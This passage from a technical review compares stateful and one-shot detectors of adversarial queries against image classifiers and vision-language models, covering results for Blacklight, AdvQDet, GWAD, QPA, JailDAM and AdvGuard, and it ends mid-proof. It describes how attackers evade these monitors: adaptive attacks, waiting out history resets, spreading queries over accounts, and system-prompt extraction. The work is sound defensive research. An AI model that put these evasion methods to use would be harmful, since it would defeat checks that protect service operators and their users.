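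The surrogate-aided attack set off even fewer alarms, 82, but it rarely succeeded, even though it had an easier target, the class that the classifier already ranked second. Every attempt used 8,192 queries. If failed attempts set off as many alarms as successful ones, an attacker would use up nearly 590 accounts per success. The averages in the table don't include the accounts used up in failed attempts.

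These results apply only to services that return labels without scores. Chen and colleagues report that a score-based version of NES could succeed against their detector, and they leave protecting services that return scores to future work.

### Detection rates of the later designs

Researchers tested the later detectors against attacks on services that return scores and on services that return only labels. ECO, Square, SimBA and ZOO use scores, while Boundary, HSJA, QEBA, SurFree, Sign-Opt and Sign-Flip need only labels. NES has a version for each. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues cite an average of 17.8 queries before QPA first detects Square on ImageNet.

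| Detector | Datasets | Standard attacks | Detection | Queries to first detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, GTSRB (road signs) | Both versions of NES, ECO, Boundary, HSJA | Every attack, and 62% to 100% of queries | 2 to 7 on average; 19 to 48 for Boundary |
| AdvQDet | CIFAR-10, ImageNet, GTSRB, Flowers, Pets | Boundary, HSJA, NES, QEBA, Square, SurFree, ZOO | 97% of attacks within three queries, 99% within five | 2.66 on average |
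| GWAD | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Boundary, HSJA, NES, SimBA, Sign-Opt, Sign-Flip | 99.4% to 100% of sampled histograms | At least 258, to fill the histogram |
| QPA | ImageNet | Square | – | 17.8 on average |

The detection rates in the table measure different things. For Blacklight, Li and colleagues count both the attacks that set off at least one alarm and the share of queries flagged. Blacklight flagged at least 95% of the queries in every attack except Boundary, where the share ranged from 62% on MNIST to 95% on ImageNet. When the service refused all flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. But in 7 of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset, fewer than half of the attacks would have finished within that limit without Blacklight, so the lack of successful attacks is only partly due to Blacklight.

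Li and colleagues also ran the same five attacks on CIFAR-10 against Chen and colleagues' detector. Attackers who continued after each alarm succeeded in 78% to 100% of attempts, depending on the attack, because they still received answers to nearly all their queries.

Blacklight was less reliable when an attack needed very few queries. To imitate a far more efficient attacker, Li and colleagues kept only ten evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight then detected 31% of label-only NES attacks and 48% of Boundary attacks, but at least 91% of the other three kinds. A larger perturbation budget also helped some attacks evade detection. At a budget of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, four times the usual limit, Blacklight detected 40% of Boundary and HSJA attacks, but every attack of the other kinds.

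In tests by Wang and colleagues, AdvQDet was the fastest detector, and none of the seven standard attacks succeeded against it on any of the five datasets. Blacklight detected only 50% of the same attacks within five queries. That figure overstates the difference between the two detectors, because Blacklight caught HSJA, QEBA and SurFree after about 7 to 11 queries, before any of them succeeded.

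Blacklight was weak against the Boundary attack in these tests. On the three datasets of larger photographs, it needed about 240 to 300 queries to detect Boundary, and between 3% and 15% of the attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues had measured an average of 48 queries for Boundary on ImageNet, so the result depends heavily on how researchers set up the attack.

To test GWAD, Park and colleagues recorded long sequences of attack queries and used it to classify histograms taken at 500 random points in each. GWAD labelled at least 99.4% of these as attacks. It also detected every histogram from QEBA and SurFree on CIFAR-10, although neither attack was in its training data. These figures measure how well GWAD works on a full histogram, but not how soon it raises an alarm or whether the attack succeeds first. GWAD was worse at identifying which attack was used. On CIFAR-10, it detected every SimBA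 histogram but identified only 5.6% of them as SimBA.

When Park and colleagues also mixed in ten ordinary queries for every attack query, GWAD's detection rate fell to almost zero. GWAD+, which screens out unrelated pictures first, still detected more than 99% of attacks of the four kinds they tried.

### A dispute over adaptive attackers

In 2023, Feng, Hooda and colleagues argued in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure against Black-box Attacks* that attackers could defeat the stateful detectors then available by adapting to them. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), can be added to most standard query attacks.

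Later tests support their conclusion. Wang and colleagues added OARS to six attacks, which then succeeded against Blacklight in 92% to 100% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 37% to 93% on ImageNet. The same attacks succeeded against Chen and colleagues' detector in 53% to 100% of attempts on CIFAR-10.

In these tests, Blacklight often raised its first alarm early but still failed to stop the attack. The OARS version of HSJA set off the first alarm after about seven queries on CIFAR-10, then went on to succeed every time. The number of queries before first detection is therefore a poor measure of prevention unless the operator can permanently exclude the attacker after one alarm.

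AdvQDet, GWAD and QPA were all tested against OARS by their designers. Ali and colleagues write that all three teams claimed a success rate of zero for the attacker. Wang and colleagues did report zero for AdvQDet in all 12 combinations of attack and dataset. For GWAD, Park and colleagues reported zero for three versions of OARS and 5% for the fourth, which was based on Square. For QPA, Li, Zhang and colleagues reported 4.08% in the first version of their paper, compared with 77.63% for Blacklight. These are large improvements, but OARS was designed to defeat older detectors.

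Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew AdvQDet's encoder and, in one case, its tuned parameters. AdvQDet raised its first alarm within five queries in both cases. But they counted any such alarm as a successful detection and didn't report how often the attacker eventually succeeded.

Ali and colleagues re-tested all three detectors and found each of them vulnerable:

- An unmodified Square attack succeeded against GWAD on 99.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ budget of 0.05.
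- Square succeeded against QPA on 32.5% of ImageNet images at the same budget, although QPA flagged 98.1% of its queries.
- A new detector-aware attack succeeded against AdvQDet on 39% of 200 ImageNet images, at AdvQDet's original limit of 0.05 and after nine restarts.

In a restart, the attacker begins again from a new random point after the operator has cleared the detector's history. The attacker retries only the images on which every earlier attempt failed, and the success rate includes successes from all runs so far. The new attack succeeded on 21% of images in the first run.

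GWAD's failure is the most surprising because the attack, Square, made no effort to avoid detection. GWAD flagged only 0.7% of Square's queries. Ali and colleagues had filled the histogram before the attack began, so a lack of data doesn't explain the failure. Square was not among the six attacks in GWAD's training data, but GWAD had detected QEBA and SurFree, which were also unfamiliar. It can therefore recognise some unfamiliar attacks but not all. Ali and colleagues also found that GWAD recognised a modified Square attack better than the ordinary one, which may be why the OARS version of Square had looked nearly harmless in the test by Park and colleagues.

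The QPA result weakens the argument that high query coverage prevents attacks. Refusing 98% of queries is enough to stop an attack that needs thousands of answers. But Wang and colleagues found that Square needed only 108 queries on average to fool an undefended ImageNet classifier, so even a few answers before the first alarm can help an attacker.

AdvQDet was the hardest of the three to defeat. In tests by Ali and colleagues, OARS with Square had a success rate of 0%, matching the original claim. Standard Square succeeded on 4.5% of images, always with the first query, when a stateful detector has no earlier queries to compare it with. The 39% figure comes from only 200 images, so its margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The success rate rose to 75.5% with more restarts and a budget of 0.09, although adding random changes to the input reduced it. Ali and colleagues assumed a service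 that returns scores and left label-only attacks on these detectors to future work.

### Five requirements for a convincing test

Ali and colleagues propose five requirements for future evaluations of stateful detectors:

1. **Measure false detections.** A detector that flags every query would stop every attack, so a detection rate means little by itself. The original tests of AdvQDet didn't include this measure, and Ali and colleagues found many false alarms on road signs.
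2. **Test under the L∞ norm.** A detector that withstands attacks with an L₂ budget may still fail against attacks with an L∞ budget. Square defeated QPA on only 1% of images in an L₂ test, compared with 32.5% in the L∞ test.
3. **Test random restarts.** The operator has to clear the history at some point, and a determined attacker can try again afterwards. The original evaluations of AdvQDet, GWAD and QPA did not cover this.
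4. **Use several realistic perturbation budgets.** A detector may work at one limit and fail at a slightly higher one. GWAD shows how much the limit can matter: Square's success rate was 63.8% at a budget of 0.01 and 99.8% at 0.05.
5. **Use an adaptive attack designed to avoid the detector.** AdvQDet's perfect record against OARS did not carry over to a new attack designed with AdvQDet in mind.

The fifth requirement is the hardest to meet because it depends on the evaluators' skill. An attack may fail because the detector is strong or because the attack is poor, as Carlini and Wagner found with one-shot detectors.

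The result can also depend on whether the service returns scores or labels and on what it does after an alarm, although neither is on the list. The detector of Chen and colleagues was tested successfully only with labels. Blacklight raised early alarms during OARS attacks that still succeeded, so researchers should report the attacker's final success rate as well as the first detection.

### Why clearing the history helps an attacker

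A stateful detector compares a query only with the records it still has, so deleting records can only remove matches. The same applies to QPA, where deleting a graph removes the total that made it suspicious. After the operator clears the history, the attacker again gets some answers before the first alarm.

If a detector allows f answers before each alarm, an attacker can stop at that point, wait for the history to expire and then resume. An attack that needs n answers then takes about n/f expiry periods, so the delay is longer for attacks that need more answers. For example, an attack that needs 1,000 answers and gets 10 per day takes 100 days.

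Li and colleagues tested this strategy against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. The quickest attack, HSJA, needed an average of 1,092 resets, or about three years if the operator cleared the history once a day. Label-only NES needed 65,837 resets, or about 180 years. Chen and colleagues estimated that one adversarial image would take more than a year against their own detector if it kept queries for 100 hours and the attacker had to wait out 97 alarms. For QPA, which also resets daily, Ali and colleagues cite the designers' estimate of 333 days.

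These estimates assume that the attacker continues one long attack. An attacker who restarts doesn't need to save progress, and each run is another chance to succeed with few queries. The nine restarts against AdvQDet amount to ten runs of up to 700 queries each, which would take about ten days if the operator cleared its history daily. Wang and colleagues don't specify how often an operator should clear the history, so the actual delay could be longer.

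Restarting the attack helps less than it would if every run had the same independent chance of success. With a 21% chance per run, ten runs would succeed on about 91% of images (1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.91), but the measured rate was 39%. Some images are evidently much harder to attack than others, so the early runs succeed on the easy ones and later runs add less.

An operator can respond by keeping records longer, but a busy service may not have room. If the operator keeps a fixed number of records, even ordinary traffic shortens the period they cover. Ten million records cover ten days at a million queries a day, but only one day at ten million.

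### Why extra accounts help

If a detector keeps a separate history for each account, an attacker can divide one attack among many accounts so that each history contains only a small part of it. An attacker could spread the 14,720 queries of the average Boundary attack over 295 accounts, at no more than 50 each, without triggering the detector of Chen and colleagues. This doesn't reduce the number of accounts needed, since an attacker who ignored the detector would lose 288, but it leaves the operator with no warning of the attack.

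Blacklight, AdvQDet and QPA solve this problem by each keeping a history shared across users, so they can match two queries no matter who sent them. However, a blocked attacker can still return with another account. Ali and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can combine extra accounts with restarts by stopping after an alarm, waiting until the shared history expires, and trying again under another name. A shared history also fills up faster than a separate one, since every user adds to it.

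GWAD has a different problem when all users share one stream, because other users' pictures arrive between the attacker's queries. In a similar test, ordinary queries mixed in with the attack reduced GWAD's detection rate to almost zero. GWAD+ can remove these pictures, but on a busy service more than 100 could arrive between two of the attacker's queries, more than its screener stores. The operator would then need a longer record or a separate stream for each account, and an attacker with many accounts could again exploit separate streams.

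## Which attacks on vision-language models can each kind see?

A stateful detector can flag an attack only after it has stored related queries, while a one-shot detector needs an image that differs measurably from a clean one. These two conditions explain most of the table below, which covers five ways to attack a VLM through an image.

| Attack | One-shot detector | Stateful detector |
|---|---|---|
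| White-box image, sent once | Often, if the attacker ignores the detector; less reliably if not | No |
| Transfer attack | Often, in the few tests on VLMs | No, unless the attacker queries the target to train the surrogate |
| Query attack in progress | Unreliably, because many queries are not yet adversarial | Usually, on image classifiers; untested on generative VLMs |
| Finished image of a query attack, sent from a fresh account | Possibly, as with a white-box image | Only if accounts share a history that still holds the attack's queries |
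| Harmful text or scene, with no pixel perturbation | Often, if the detector looks for harmful content | Not on a single upload; repeated attempts only if the detector compares meaning |

### Images that need no trial queries

A stateful detector misses an adversarial image made with white-box access because the attacker sends it no trial queries. It misses most transfer attacks for the same reason, and Wang and colleagues list these attacks as a limitation of AdvQDet. A history shared across users would match an adversarial image if someone uploaded it again, but it would also match any harmless picture that two people upload.

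A one-shot detector can still catch such images. On generative VLMs, PIP caught nearly all the white-box images at the budget used in its training, and nearly all the Attack-Bard pictures, but neither test included an attacker who tried to evade it. On a CLIP-style model, the response-profile detector did much worse when the attacker took the detector into account.

Some transfer attacks do query the target, because the attacker trains the surrogate on the target's answers. Hooda and colleagues describe one such method, Jacobian-based augmentation, which creates each new query by perturbing an earlier one, so the queries are similar enough for a stateful detector to match. An attacker who already has a suitable surrogate, such as an open VLM, can skip these queries.

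### Query attacks, before and after they succeed

Query attacks on VLMs are a real threat, although the available figures suggest black-box attacks do less damage than white-box ones. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) measured several attacks while testing a defence that rewords the user's question and combines the answers. White-box PGD with a budget of 2/255 reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on questions about photographs from 86% to 45%. Under AttackVLM, a black-box framework with transfer and query attacks, an undefended model still scored 75%. Xu and colleagues don't separate the two, so the damage from queries alone is unknown. Their tests on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini used only transferred images. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) also reports successful black-box attacks on VLMs.

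While a query attack is running, a one-shot detector is unlikely to flag the near-copies that the model still answers correctly. Many queries also have much weaker perturbations than the images used to test one-shot detectors, and PIP became far less reliable as perturbations got weaker. But some queries are already adversarial, and Square sometimes succeeds with its first, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they write that detectors developed for white-box attacks can't be applied to these intermediate queries.

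Stateful detectors are designed for this stage, and on image classifiers they seldom missed a standard attack completely.

An attacker who succeeds may then send the finished image from a new account. A one-shot detector has the same task as with a white-box image, though its detection rate may differ because most of the tests used gradient-based attacks. A stateful detector that keeps a separate history for each account misses the image. One that shares a history across accounts can catch it, because the attacker has normally sent the finished image once already to check that it works. The new upload then exactly matches a stored query, unless the operator has deleted the record.

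Even then, the operator's response matters. If AdvQDet matches the successful attack image itself, it returns the stored answer, which is the wrong one the attacker wanted.

### Harmful text and scenes

A detector that checks for the effects of small perturbations may not flag an image that contains a written instruction or a dangerous scene. Other one-shot detectors check for harmful meaning instead.

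Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMShield*, use CLIP to turn the image into 768 numbers and the user's text into another 768. A small neural network then classifies the combined list. They report that fewer than 2.13% of attacks from datasets outside the training data succeeded, while 96.3% to 100% of harmless prompts passed. One-shot detection of harmful content can also include perturbed images. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests a single detector on both manipulated prompts and gradient-based perturbations.

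The "adaptive memory" in JailDAM, a detector by Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), is a bank of unsafe concepts, not a history of queries. GPT-4o wrote the concepts from content policies, 40 for each category of harm. Those for privacy violations include "data breaches" and "phishing attempts". JailDAM uses CLIP to measure how similar the image and text are to each concept. An autoencoder then compresses the list of similarities and tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder was trained only on harmless inputs, so a large reconstruction error suggests a harmful one.

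Some inputs cause JailDAM to replace the least-used concept in its bank with the part of the input that the closest concepts don't account for. An earlier query can therefore affect a later verdict, so the adaptive version is not strictly one-shot. But JailDAM keeps no record of each account's queries and doesn't check whether successive images resemble one another, so a thousand near-copies of a harmless photograph would not raise an alarm merely for being similar.

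On three collections of jailbreak prompts, many of which put harmful requests into images, Nian and colleagues report ROC-AUCs of 94.7%, 96.1% and 94.7% for the adaptive version of their detector. In a separate test of the updating step, the adaptive version scored 94.7%, 94.5% and 87.3%, compared with 90.4%, 83.8% and 85.3% without updates. Its scores in the two tests differ on the second and third collections, so the benefit of updating is uncertain and could be either 2 or 9 percentage points on the third. The harmless inputs came from a different collection, so some of the measured separation may reflect differences between collections rather than harmfulness.

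A stateful detector misses a harmful image that arrives only once. An attacker who tries several times can keep the request written in the image the same while changing the font, layout and background. These versions may have few pixels in common, so a detector built to match noisy copies could miss them.

### What changes from a classifier to a VLM

Most stateful detectors compare only images, but a query to a generative VLM also contains text. Jain and colleagues define a separate perturbation for each type of input, such as altered pixels in an image or edited words in a prompt. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a black-box attack in which a second model exchanges messages with the target and refines prompts that combine images and text. An attacker can therefore change the image, the question, or both from one query to the next.

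The answer is different too. A score-returning classifier gives the attacker a number to raise, but a VLM returns a sentence, so the attacker must compute a number from its wording. One way is

L(x, q) = sim(T(F(x, q)), T(y*)),

where F(x, q) is the model's answer to image x and question q, y* is the answer the attacker wants, T is a text encoder and sim is cosine similarity. An attacker who wants any wrong answer can instead lower the similarity to the original one.

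This feedback can be noisy. *MAA* (2025), which uses CLIP's text encoder to compare a model's answers on clean and adversarial images, notes that a large VLM can answer the same input differently at different times. Suppose that repeated queries with one image give scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a query attacker wants to compare two noisy copies whose average scores differ by 0.002. To reduce the standard error of the comparison to 0.002, the attacker must send each copy 2 × (0.05/0.002)² = 1,250 times. If adding stronger noise to the image increases the difference to 0.02, sending each copy 13 times is enough to reduce the standard error to 0.02.

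Repeated queries give a stateful detector many identical images to match. Stronger noise makes the images less alike and can defeat Blacklight's fingerprints. An operator can remove the randomness in the model's answers by making it always choose the most probable next word. But a tiny change in pixels may then leave the answer unchanged, which tells the attacker as little as an unchanged label from a label-only classifier.

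A successful attack is also harder to define for a vision-language model than for a classifier. *QAVA* (2025) looks for an answer that is semantically distant from the original, so someone has to decide how distant is enough. In white-box tests by Xu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on questions fell by nearly half, but the average similarity score for its captions fell only from 0.858 to 0.753. The number of caption attacks counted as successful would depend on the chosen cut-off.

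Some stateful signals also depend on labels. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes "boundary detection", which flags a series of queries as suspicious if two class probabilities stay nearly equal. A generative VLM has probabilities for words but no fixed list of classes to compare. Detectors that examine only the queries, such as Blacklight and AdvQDet, don't have this problem.

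### What a similarity measure must recognise

A detector that compares only images would catch an attacker who sends noisy copies of a picture with the same question, but it would not distinguish someone who rewords a forbidden request about one picture from someone who asks several ordinary questions about it. The detector therefore has to compare the text as well, but combining image and text similarity into a single score can hide useful evidence.

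For example, suppose a detector scales the image vector and the text vector to the same length, joins them end to end, and measures the cosine similarity between joined vectors. The result is the average of the image similarity and the text similarity. If two queries have near-copy images with a similarity of 0.98 and texts with a similarity of 0.30, the combined score is 0.64. AdvQDet's threshold for larger photographs is 0.9, so a detector using that threshold would miss the pair. An attacker could lower the text similarity by adding a different irrelevant paragraph to each question.

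Comparing images and text separately would preserve the evidence from the images. The detector would also need to recognise reworded requests and compare text inside images with text the user types. Otherwise, an attacker could make a repeated request look new by moving it from the text box into an image.

### Evidence from image classifiers and text models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a stateful detector for adversarial images on a generative VLM. All five stateful detectors described above were tested on image classifiers. AdvQDet comes closest, because Wang and colleagues include image captioning in their formal definition of an attack, but their experiments don't cover captioning.

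There is, however, evidence from text-only language models. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which tries to stop attackers from recovering a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. An attacker may ask for the prompt in many related queries that each look harmless alone.

AdvGuard first uses a one-shot text classifier to block obvious attempts. It then converts each remaining query into a vector that represents its meaning, and links the query to the most similar earlier one in the session if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Like QPA, AdvGuard adds up the similarities in each connected group and passes groups with unusually high totals to a graph neural network. This analysis begins when a group contains 30 queries. AdvGuard uses only the queries, so it doesn't need to interpret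 the model's answers.

Nayan and colleagues mixed the queries of four attacks with nine times as many harmless ones. AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack queries and flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless queries. AdvGuard caught at least 94% of the queries from LeakAgent, which uses a trained agent to write them, while the one-shot detector PromptGuard caught about 35%.

In a further test on conversations, AdvGuard's one-shot stage caught 69% of attack queries by itself, and adding the history-based test for unusual group totals increased this to 100%. But the one-shot stage caught at least 95% in five other collections of extraction prompts, so the benefit of a history depends on the attack.

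AdvGuard also helped when attackers could adjust their queries after each reply. On four language models, it cut the rate at which two such attacks recovered the exact system prompt from 73–95% to at most 1%. PromptKeeper, a defence that examines the model's replies instead of tracking queries, also kept the rate to at most 1%.

Both attacks predate AdvGuard, so they were not designed to avoid its graph. Nayan and colleagues also exclude attackers who coordinate several accounts, and they leave multimodal attacks to future work. Their results support using a query history with a generative model when related queries share a meaning, but don't show how to handle images. If AdvGuard compared only the text sent to a VLM, it would link an attacker's noisy copies of an image because the question stayed the same. It would also link a hundred unrelated holiday photographs if a user asked "What is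 in this picture?" about each one.

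## How often does each kind raise a false alarm?

A one-shot detector raises false alarms on clean images that differ from the clean images used to build it. If it was built from holiday photographs, a single X-ray might set it off but pass a stateful detector. A stateful detector raises false alarms on clean images that resemble earlier queries, even if each image is ordinary. It might flag snapshots from a series of a hundred of the same dog, which the one-shot detector might pass.

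### Small rates on a busy service

Suppose a service receives a million images a day, ten of them adversarial. A one-shot detector with a false-positive rate of 1% per image flags about 10,000 clean images and at most ten adversarial ones, so about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. If an employee needs 30 seconds to check each alarm, one day's alarms take 83 hours.

In general, the share of alarms that are true is

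πD / [πD + (1 − π)F],

where π is the share of images that are adversarial, D is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate. Here π is 0.00001. Even if the detector catches every adversarial image, F has to fall to about 0.001%, or one clean image in 100,000, before half the alarms are true.

Query attacks change this calculation because one attack produces many queries. Suppose one attacker sends 10,000 of the day's million queries, and a stateful detector flags 99% of the attacker's queries and 0.1% of everyone else's. It raises 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so 91% of the alarms are true. But the true alarms all concern one attacker, while the false ones may affect up to 990 other customers.

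For those customers, the rate per account matters more than the rate per query. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate of F per query, an account that sends n harmless queries has a probability of 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ of at least one. At 0.1% per query, this is 9.5% for 100 queries, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. An operator who wants only 1% of accounts to have a false alarm within 1,000 queries needs a rate of about 0.001% per query.

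The harm from a false alarm depends on how the operator responds. If the service refuses only the flagged query, a customer loses one answer in a thousand. If it cancels the account, as Chen and colleagues propose, an ordinary customer is more likely than not to lose the account within 700 queries. Chen and colleagues chose the 0.1% rate themselves and note that practical use may require a lower one. Some earlier research on detecting adversarial images used a rate of about 5%. At that rate, the same customer would probably lose the account within 14 queries.

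False alarms are unlikely to be independent in practice. Suppose 1,000 accounts send 1,000 queries each, and the detector raises 1,000 false alarms. If the alarms fall at random, about 630 accounts receive at least one. But if the detector flags every close match, one account that uploads 1,000 almost identical pictures could trigger nearly all of them. The average rate per query is the same in both cases, so an operator also needs to know how many accounts receive false alarms.

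### What ROC-AUC leaves out

ROC-AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, each have a ROC-AUC of 95%. A scores 90% of adversarial images higher than any clean image, and scores the other 10% no differently from clean ones. B scores every adversarial image higher than 95% of clean images but lower than the remaining 5%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, A catches about 90% of adversarial images and B catches none.

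ROC-AUC is the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. False-positive rates below 0.1% therefore contribute at most 0.1 percentage points to ROC-AUC. A detector could catch no adversarial inputs in that range and still have a ROC-AUC of 99.9%.

The table applies published results to the service with ten adversarial images in a million. The PIP and NEARSIDE results come from generative VLMs, and the response-profile detector's results come from a CLIP-style model. None of the attackers tried to avoid detection.

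| Detector and test | False-positive rate per image | True-positive rate | False alarms per day | True alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP, COCO photographs | 1% | 96.5% | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| NEARSIDE, hardest LLaVA test set | About 1% | 43% | 10,000 | 4.3 |
| Response profile, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 92.9% | 50,000 | 9.3 |
| Response profile without stability features, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 86.6% | 50,000 | 8.7 |

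Even the lowest false-positive rate here is a thousand times the rate at which half the alarms would be true. The rate can also rise on a different set of photographs. PIP flagged 10% of clean ImageNet images, which would mean 100,000 false alarms among a million clean images a day.

To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers need about 3,000 independent clean images with no false alarms. To show that it is below 0.001%, they need about 300,000. The Attack-Bard test of PIP used 200 clean images, which is too few to establish either limit.

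### Calibrating a threshold on unrelated pictures

Chen and colleagues set their 0.1% false-alarm rate using the CIFAR-10 training set, sent in random order, so about 50 of its 50,000 pictures would raise an alarm.

This procedure measures how often unrelated pictures resemble one another by chance, but real users send related pictures, such as several views of one product or a series of photographs from one event. Averaging over 50 neighbours prevents a few near-copies from raising a false alarm, but a user who sends a hundred can still be flagged. The calibration may also be too favourable because it reuses the images that the encoder was trained to separate, and new pictures may lie closer together.

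Li and colleagues similarly assume that harmless queries are seldom as close together as attack queries. They measured Blacklight's false-positive rate on the test images of four standard classification datasets. The rate was below 0.1% at the default setting, which flags a query if it shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with an earlier one. These datasets contain mostly distinct pictures, and three of them have fewer than 13,000 test images. A busy service with a shared history would compare each query with far more records, so its false-positive rate could be much higher.

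Lowering Blacklight's detection threshold can detect more attacks, but it also raises more false alarms. When Li and colleagues lowered the threshold from 25 shared hashes to 15 on CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate rose from 0.0% to 0.74% per query. At a perturbation budget of 0.2, detection of the Boundary attack rose from 40% to 95%, but detection of HSJA stayed at 40%. At the lower threshold, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day would refuse about 7,400 of them.

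*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tests detectors on harmless queries that resemble one another. The researchers created 100 sequences of 50 queries for each of four types of traffic. One type contained the opening queries of five different attacks, and another contained copies of a single picture with random Gaussian noise. Blacklight flagged every sequence of highly similar queries, including the harmless ones. Finer rounding steps reduced its false alarms but made it miss more attacks. The paper's own detector, which also examines the model's answers, raised no false alarms and detected a similar share of attacks to Blacklight. Zero false alarms in 100 sequences is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% per sequence.

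### AdvQDet on traffic signs

Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet on GTSRB, a collection of German road signs. They counted a false positive when an image set off an alarm by matching an image of a different class. The table gives the false-positive rate for each class at two cosine-similarity thresholds. The samples ranged from 60 to 720 images per class.

| Sign | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 |
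|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 | 100% | 33.3% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Bump ahead | 76.7% | 40.0% |
| Turn right ahead | 68.1% | 6.7% |
| Pedestrian | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |

The 0.95 column is the fairer test, because AdvQDet's designers chose that threshold for road signs and used 0.90 only for larger photographs. Even at 0.95, the false-positive rate was over 30% for four of the seven signs. Speed-limit signs look alike except for their digits, and an encoder trained to give near-copies similar vectors may also give similar vectors to a 30 sign and an 80 sign. Stop signs have a distinctive shape and caused few false alarms at 0.95.

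The definition excludes matches within a class. If two harmless users upload different photographs of stop signs and AdvQDet matches them, Ali and colleagues don't count a false positive. The table may therefore understate how often AdvQDet would flag harmless images. It does include matches between classes, which are the most damaging because AdvQDet answers a matched query with the stored answer to the earlier one. If a sign for 80 matches a stored sign for 30, the service returns "30", so the detector causes the kind of error it should prevent, even with no attacker.

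The table covers only seven of the dataset's 43 classes, all of them standardised objects, so its figures don't estimate the false-alarm rate for ordinary photographs. They may be a better guide to other collections where pictures differ by a small detail.

### Harmless traffic on a vision-language model

Users of generative VLMs may send many pictures of that sort, such as forms and screenshots. There appear to be no published measurements of how similar successive images on a VLM service are, or of how often a stateful detector would flag them. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that 16% of the ordinary queries in one sample were linked to other queries in QPA's graphs, but they studied image classifiers. The cases below are therefore inferences from how the detectors work.

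A chat program may resend the whole conversation, including the picture, to the model at each turn. In a ten-turn conversation about one photograph, Blacklight would find a perfect match at every turn after the first and refuse nine of the ten requests. AdvQDet would return its stored answer, even though the user had asked a new question. Chen and colleagues' detector would be less likely to raise an alarm, because only nine of the 50 neighbours it averages over would be identical. An operator could avoid most of these alarms by checking an image only when it first appears in a conversation. But an attacker could then resend one image unchecked and learn from the repeated answers if they vary at random.

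Video produces longer runs of similar images. Someone who uploads one frame per second from a fixed camera sends 51 frames in less than a minute, which could be enough for the detector of Chen and colleagues to raise an alarm and for the operator to cancel the account. QPA could also give the video a high anomaly score. Ten minutes of video contain 600 frames, and if each has a similarity of 0.8 to its closest predecessor, the graph's total is 599 × 0.8, or about 479, compared with 59.7 for the attack in the earlier example, which had 200 queries at a similarity of 0.3. To avoid a false alarm, QPA's neural network would have to classify the video as harmless from its graph.

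GWAD examines angles instead of closeness, but a fixed camera may also produce angles like those of an attack. If the scene stays still, successive frames differ only by random noise from the camera's sensor. If that noise is independent and equally strong in each frame, the delta similarity is about −0.5, as it is for HSJA's noisy copies. HSJA also produces peaks at −1 and 1, so GWAD's classifier might still distinguish the camera from the attack.

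A program that operates a computer through a VLM may send a new screenshot after each click. Screenshots have no sensor noise, so unchanged parts of the screen keep exactly the same pixel values. If a click changes a fifth of Blacklight's windows, about 40 of the 50 hashes still match, well above the threshold of 25. Blacklight would keep flagging screenshots until about half the windows had changed.

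Two scanned copies of a tax form may differ only in a few lines of handwriting, just as speed-limit signs differ only in their digits. Because AdvQDet shares its history across accounts, a false match could return an answer about another customer's form, including private details. Blank paper may also cause hashes to match by accident. Li and colleagues used a longer window for handwritten digits because those images have large black backgrounds, which suggests that uniform areas need special treatment.

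Repetition alone doesn't cause false alarms in a one-shot detector. But if the detector has no random steps, a clean image that raises a false alarm once will do so every time the user sends it. If a hospital submits only X-rays to a service whose detector was built from everyday photographs, the detector might flag most of them.

### A theorem on detection and false positives

Raising a stateful detector's distance threshold can only add matches, among attack queries and harmless queries alike. Hooda and colleagues derived a mathematical limit on how much detection is possible at a given false-positive rate. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

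- The attacker starts from a natural image x and adds Gaussian noise δ, with standard deviation β in each of the image's d pixel values.
- The detector computes features H(x) and flags a query if its features lie within a distance τ of those of an earlier query.
- The features preserve distances to within fixed factors K_L and K_U. For any two images, K_L‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U‖x₁ − x₂‖.

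Let α_det be the probability that the noisy copy matches the original, and α_fp the probability that two random natural images match. Let M be the average distance between two natural images. The theorem states that

α_det ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R), where R = (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α_fp).

The right-hand side is the probability that the noise is no longer than R. Hooda and colleagues write it with gamma functions, which give the distribution of the length of Gaussian noise. The proof has three steps:

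1. If the noisy copy matches the original, their features are at most τ apart. The lower distance factor then implies that ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L.
2. A share 1 − α_fp of natural pairs don't match, and the images in each of these pairs must be more than τ/K_U apart. By Markov's inequality, at most a share K_U M/τ of pairs can be that far apart. So 1 − α_fp ≤ K_U M/τ, which means that τ ≤ K_U M/(1 − α_fp).
3. Substituting this largest possible τ into the first step gives ‖δ‖ ≤ R.

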